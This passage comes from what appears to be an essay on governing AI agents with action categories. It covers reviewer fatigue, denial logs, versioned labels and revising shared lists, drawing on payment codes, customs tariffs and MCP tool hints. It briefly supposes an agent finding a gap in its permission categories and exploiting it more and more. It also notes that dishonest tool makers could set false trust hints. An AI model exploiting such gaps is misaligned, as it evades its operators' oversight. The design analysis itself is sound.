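The calculation also treats *q* as fixed, although reviewers may become less attentive as the system sends them more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. With the second guard, the person may be approving everything by the three-hundredth harmless request. The paper finds that safety peaks when the guard sends only some of the actions to the reviewer. At the 5% catch rate of Anthropic's testers late in a session, asking costs the team $50.50 per action, slightly more than allowing everything without review.

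A team that sends every unknown action to a person may make its reviewers worse at judging the few that matter. It would do better to refuse some kinds of unknown action automatically, allow those whose effects it can contain, and send only the rest to reviewers.

Even when unknown actions are refused automatically, someone still has to read the record. Visa lets banks use its miscellaneous codes only when no specific code fits, but an agent's unknown actions have no such limit and can accumulate quickly. In Uchibeke's contest, 1,453 of the 2,419 denials (60%) had the same reason code, for an unknown capability. The code shows that the agent lacked permission but not what it was trying to do, so a reviewer has to open the individual log entries to find out.

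Checking a few entries at random won't reliably find the dangerous ones. If the log holds 1,000 unknown actions and 5 of them are harmful, someone who reads 50 has about a 23% chance of seeing one or more. Oswal and Cadeddu use a single row for each type, so if those 1,000 attempts involved twelve tools, the operator would have twelve rows to read. But attempts to create a guest account for the auditors and one for a stranger would share a row, and without the parameter values the operator couldn't tell that the agent had attempted both.

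## How should the list of categories be revised?

An operator who finds a month of refused guest accounts in the log will probably want to add "grant access" to the list. A team that owns its list can do this in an afternoon. But when thousands of organisations share a list, somebody has to decide which additions to make, and every organisation has to relabel the actions that the new category now covers.

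| | Payment codes | Tariff categories | MCP hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a category | A bank that belongs to the card network | Governments and international organisations | Anyone, though a proposal needs a working group or the core maintainers to sponsor it |
| Who decides | The card network, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for the common list | The governments that have signed the treaty | The protocol's core maintainers |
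| How long it takes | About three months from announcement to use, in the case of vehicle charging | Usually five years between editions | Releases every six months from March 2027, but no new hint since March 2025 |
| Who relabels | Merchants' banks | Customs authorities and importers | The maker of each tool |

### Charging an electric car

Until October 2019, Visa had no code for charging an electric car. Visa's *New Merchant Category Code for Electric Vehicle Charging* (2019) explained that the sale partly fit two existing codes, automated fuel dispensers (5542) and parking (7523). A charger supplies energy, like a petrol pump, but charging takes longer and costs less on average, and the driver has to park to do it. The choice of code also affected how the payment worked, since a fuel pump may test a card with a $1 request before the final amount is known.

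Visa announced a new code for electric vehicle charging, 5552, in July 2019 and introduced it that October. Mastercard adopted the same number in July 2020, according to *Merchant category code (MCC) for EV charging*, a page from the payment terminal supplier CCV. But some merchants kept using other codes, and in July 2021 Visa's *Reminder and FAQs About Using MCC 5552 for Electric Vehicle Charging* told them to switch immediately. Cal-ITP's *Fact sheet*, from a Californian state project on travel payments, describes the same problem in 2023. A prepaid card that a public programme had restricted to transport could be declined for a legitimate charging session because the merchant had the wrong code.

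Nobody seems to have objected to the category, so the slow part was probably relabelling merchants who already had a code. Some cases also remained awkward to classify. A car park that charges for parking but gives away the electricity keeps the parking code, while one that charges for both can use the code for whichever service brings in more money, or use both codes separately.

Bicycle and scooter hire still had no code of their own when Cal-ITP raised the matter with four card networks. The networks agreed that this was a problem but expected little progress until people spent more on these services. Waiting is reasonable when a missing code mostly costs customers a discount. An operator of AI agents shouldn't wait for a type of action to become common before adding a category for it, because an agent may cause serious harm by giving the wrong outsider access to a folder just once.

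### The gun-shop code

Gun shops used to share codes with sporting goods shops and general stores. In September 2022, ISO approved a separate code, 5723, at the request of Amalgamated Bank. The bank, New York officials and California's teachers' pension fund had campaigned for it, as Braun (2022) reported in *Credit card code that would let financial institutions flag unusually large gun sales*. Supporters hoped that banks would notice suspicious buying before a mass shooting.

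Later that month, 24 state attorneys general threatened the card networks with legal action if they adopted the code, according to Jenner & Block's *Client Alert*. Opponents feared a register of gun owners. The code identifies only the shop, so a bank can't tell whether a customer bought a rifle or a gun safe. But a bank can still infer more from a large payment at a gun shop than from one at a sports shop, as the code's supporters wanted and its opponents feared.

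The card networks paused their work on the merchant category code for gun stores in March 2023, and states then passed conflicting laws. California required banks to assign the code by 1 May 2025, and Colorado and New York passed similar laws. Other states banned it. Arkansas enacted its ban in April 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). The Shooting Wire, a gun-industry newsletter, reported that this brought the number of states with bans to 20 (*Behind State-Level Momentum, Federal Anti-Credit Card Tracking Code Legislation Moves Forward*, 2025).

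The result is a single international code whose use depends on the state. Bank of America's *MCC 5723 Guns and Ammunition* (2025) tells merchants to use it only where the law requires it, so identical shops in California and Arkansas get different codes. The states that require it also define its coverage differently. California and Colorado apply it to merchants whose highest sales in the state come from guns, accessories and ammunition. New York also includes merchants whose business involves buying, selling or storing ammunition there. A comparison of gun-shop spending across the country would therefore reflect differences in state law as well as in spending.

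Congress has two opposing bills on a separate merchant code for gun shops. The *Merchant Codes Can Save Lives Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced in January, would stop states from banning the code. H.R. 1181 would forbid networks to require it and would override state and local laws on the subject (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). The House passed H.R. 1181 on 14 July 2026, but a gun-rights campaigner who supports the bill told Barker (*Supporters say House action protects gun-owner privacy*, 2026) that it had no realistic chance of getting the 60 votes it needs in the Senate.

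The two sides in this dispute disagreed about whether anyone should be able to single out gun shops, not about whether banks could label them correctly. A company could face a similar dispute if it added "contact a regulator" or "contact a journalist" to its agent's list. Even if the labels were always right, they would let the company find or block employees who used the agent to report wrongdoing. Leaving such messages under "send outside" makes the company's rule less precise but protects those employees.

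### New editions of the tariff

The Harmonized System gets a new edition about every five years. Governments propose amendments to committees of the World Customs Organization, which collect the successful ones into a package. After the organization's council adopts the package, governments have six months to object, and an objection that is not withdrawn blocks the amendment. Countries then have about two years to rewrite their own tariffs.

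The 2022 edition of the Harmonized System, the international classification of traded goods, contained 351 sets of amendments. These gave smartphones their own subheading and created a heading, 8806, for unmanned aircraft. Consumer drones had been on sale for about a decade by then, and customs officials could classify a camera drone as either an aircraft or a camera. The new heading settled that question and sorts most drones by maximum take-off weight. A legal note excludes flying toys designed only for amusement, so officials now have to decide when a small drone is a toy.

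The next edition takes effect on 1 January 2028, six years after the last one instead of the usual five, because the pandemic delayed the work. Its 299 sets of amendments include new categories for plastic waste, dietary supplements, vaccines and emergency medical equipment. New editions also remove entries for goods that countries hardly trade any more, which keeps the list from growing indefinitely.

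### Proposals for new hints

MCP has had the same four behavioural hints since March 2025. A year later, contributors had five proposals open for new hints or closely related features. GitHub and OpenAI jointly drafted one on trust and data sensitivity after finding gaps when they ran MCP in their own products. Another proposed a broad set of labels for governance and user experience. The other three each proposed a single hint: unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint.

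The maintainers suggested five questions for judging such proposals. Suppose the maker of a mail-search tool could mark it as returning private data.

- *Would any client behave differently?* Yes, a client could require approval for every outgoing message after the tool has run.
- *Does the hint need trust to be useful?* Only partly. A false warning costs some extra prompts, but a client can't safely relax because an unknown maker left the warning out.
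- *Could a private field do the job?* MCP lets makers attach extra fields under a heading called `_meta`. That is enough for a company that runs both the server and the client, but an off-the-shelf client won't understand a field it has never encountered.
- *Does it help with combinations?* Yes. The client could notice that a session has private data, strangers' content and a way to send messages out.
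- *Is it a hint or a contract?* If the company needs a guarantee that private data won't leave, it is asking for a contract, which belongs in the software that enforces permissions.

A "trusted" hint that a server set for itself would fail the second test, because a dishonest server would set it too.

These questions should keep out labels that nobody would use, but the first creates a circular problem because client developers and toolmakers each have little reason to adopt a label before the other does. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol project reported that no client let users filter tools by the existing hints or showed the hints in approval prompts. The nearest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. Companies wanted more labels, while many developers of autonomous agents preferred sandboxes and regarded confirmations as a nuisance.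 The maintainers therefore suggest trying a new label in `_meta` first and proposing it later with evidence from real use.

The protocol had adopted no new hint by November 2026. In April the maintainers set up an interest group to review the proposals, but Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* allows the group only to make recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the changelog for the July release, contains no additional tool hint. Model Context Protocol's (2026) roadmap, updated in November, doesn't make tool hints a priority, so proposals for them face a longer queue and need a stronger justification. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, by which time the four hints will be two years old.

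One draft that the interest group is discussing would change how hints work without adding new ones. A file tool that can both read and delete must now carry the deletion warning even when the agent only wants to read. Under the draft, the client could send the server the planned arguments and ask which hints apply to that call. This would separate some actions that now share a category, but the server would still supply the answer, so a dishonest maker could lie about each call.

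The July release did change how the protocol adds and removes features. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a new feature can start as an optional extension, and that a proposal for the main standard can't become final until the official test suite includes a matching test. Once the maintainers mark a feature for removal, they must wait at least twelve months before taking it out. They are already considering removing a different set of labels, which describe content's intended audience and priority, because few developers have adopted them.

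### What an old label meant

Revising a definition can also make old records harder to compare with new ones. Suppose the finance team's "send outside" category covers only emails to outside addresses until 1 March, when the team adds uploads to folders that outsiders can open. The log shows 40 actions under "send outside" in February and 65 in April. Someone who sees only the labels can't tell whether the agent sent more information out or the increase came from the broader definition.

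Oswal and Cadeddu solve this by never editing a definition. A change produces a new numbered version, the old version stays on file, and every log entry points to the version that applied at the time.

| Date | Action | Label | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Upload the report to the auditors' folder | Write | 1 |
| 10 April | Upload the report to the auditors' folder | Send outside | 2 |

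Without the last column, an investigator might conclude that somebody had mislabelled the February upload. With it, both labels are clearly correct.

To compare the two months, the team also needs a conversion table.

| Label in version 1 | Label in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Send outside | Send outside |
| Write | "Send outside" for an upload to a folder that outsiders could open, otherwise "write" |

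The first row needs no further information, but the second depends on the folder's sharing settings in February, which the log may not include. In the earlier notation, let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the old and new labelling functions. A table *T* can convert every old label by itself only if

*c*₂(*a*) = *T*(*c*₁(*a*)) for every action *a*

Old records can be converted to the revised categories when a revision renames or merges categories, but not when it splits a category or moves some of its members elsewhere. The World Customs Organization publishes tables that link the codes in successive editions of its goods classification, but they can't be used to work out how many of the cameras in an old trade record were drones.

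In the team's case, it is easier to convert April's count back to version 1. If 27 of April's 65 actions were uploads, the other 38 were emails, which would have counted under version 1. In that case, the agent sent slightly fewer emails outside than in February. For other revisions, the team could label each action under both versions for a month to see how much of any change came from the new definition.

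If the log records recipients and sharing settings, the team can relabel old actions under any later definition that depends on those facts. But the log then also collects confidential information in one place, so the team has to decide which facts are worth keeping before it knows what the next revision will require.

Since July 2026, every MCP request has had to include its protocol version. Anyone reading a log of complete requests can therefore tell which official definition of "destructive" applied, but not whether the tool's maker later changed the tool's label. Corrections can also reach clients late. A server now states how long a client may reuse its list of tools. If that period is a day, a client that hasn't signed up for notices of changes could keep treating a tool as read-only for a day after the tool's maker has corrected the hint.

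### How often to revise

Frequent revision closes gaps sooner, but every revision means new labels, new rules and another conversion table. Suppose *n* new kinds of action appear each year, each costs a team *L* a year until it has a category, and each revision costs the team *C*. If the team revises every *T* years, a new kind of action waits *T*/2 years on average, so the yearly cost is

*C*/*T* + *nLT*/2

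This is lowest when

*T* = √(2*C*/*nL*)

If 12 new kinds of action appear each year, each costs $2,000 per year until it is added to the list, and each revision costs $500, the team should revise the list about every two and a half months to minimize the total cost.

If many teams share the list, each still pays $500 to adapt to a revision, but a typical new kind of action may matter to only some of them. If it matters to one team in ten, the average loss per team falls to a tenth, and the best interval between revisions rises to nearly eight months. If it matters to one in a hundred, the best interval is about two years. A shared list should therefore usually change less often than a private one, and the Harmonized System's five-year interval may be sensible for a list that nearly every customs authority has to adopt.

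The calculation assumes that a gap does the same amount of harm every month. That is roughly true of a missing code for scooter hire, but the harm may grow if an agent discovers a gap and uses it more and more. A dangerous gap needs an emergency rule, even if the permanent category is not added until the next edition. When a revision moves actions into a new category, the team has to choose a rule for it. The cautious choice is to apply the strictest rule that previously covered any of those actions, and to relax it after a review.

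### One shared list or many

Oswal and Cadeddu let each customer write its own list, because a shop that relied on the vendor's list might have to wait for an update before governing an agent that gives refunds. A customer's own list can also include distinctions that matter only to that organisation, such as whether a recipient is one of its auditors.

If each organisation kept its own list of categories, toolmakers couldn't label their tools for thousands of different lists, so each organisation would have to label every tool itself. Comparing logs between organisations would also require a conversion table for each pair, or 45 tables for ten organisations. With a shared list, ten organisations would need only ten tables, each converting between one organisation's categories and the shared ones.

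The Harmonized System combines the two approaches. Countries can subdivide its shared six-digit groups, but each national code must belong to exactly one group. An operator could likewise divide a shared "send outside" category into "send to auditors" and "send to others". The toolmaker would supply the shared label, and the operator's checkpoint would look up the recipient to choose between the two subcategories. An outsider could still count both kinds together.

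This works only if each local category fits inside a single shared one. If the shared list labels emails "send outside" and folder uploads "write", a finance team's local category "share with auditors" would include some of both, so the team couldn't place it under either. The team could instead record the recipient as a separate label alongside the shared one, and write its rule for the auditors using both. If many organisations add the same label, that would be good evidence for including it in the next edition of the shared list.
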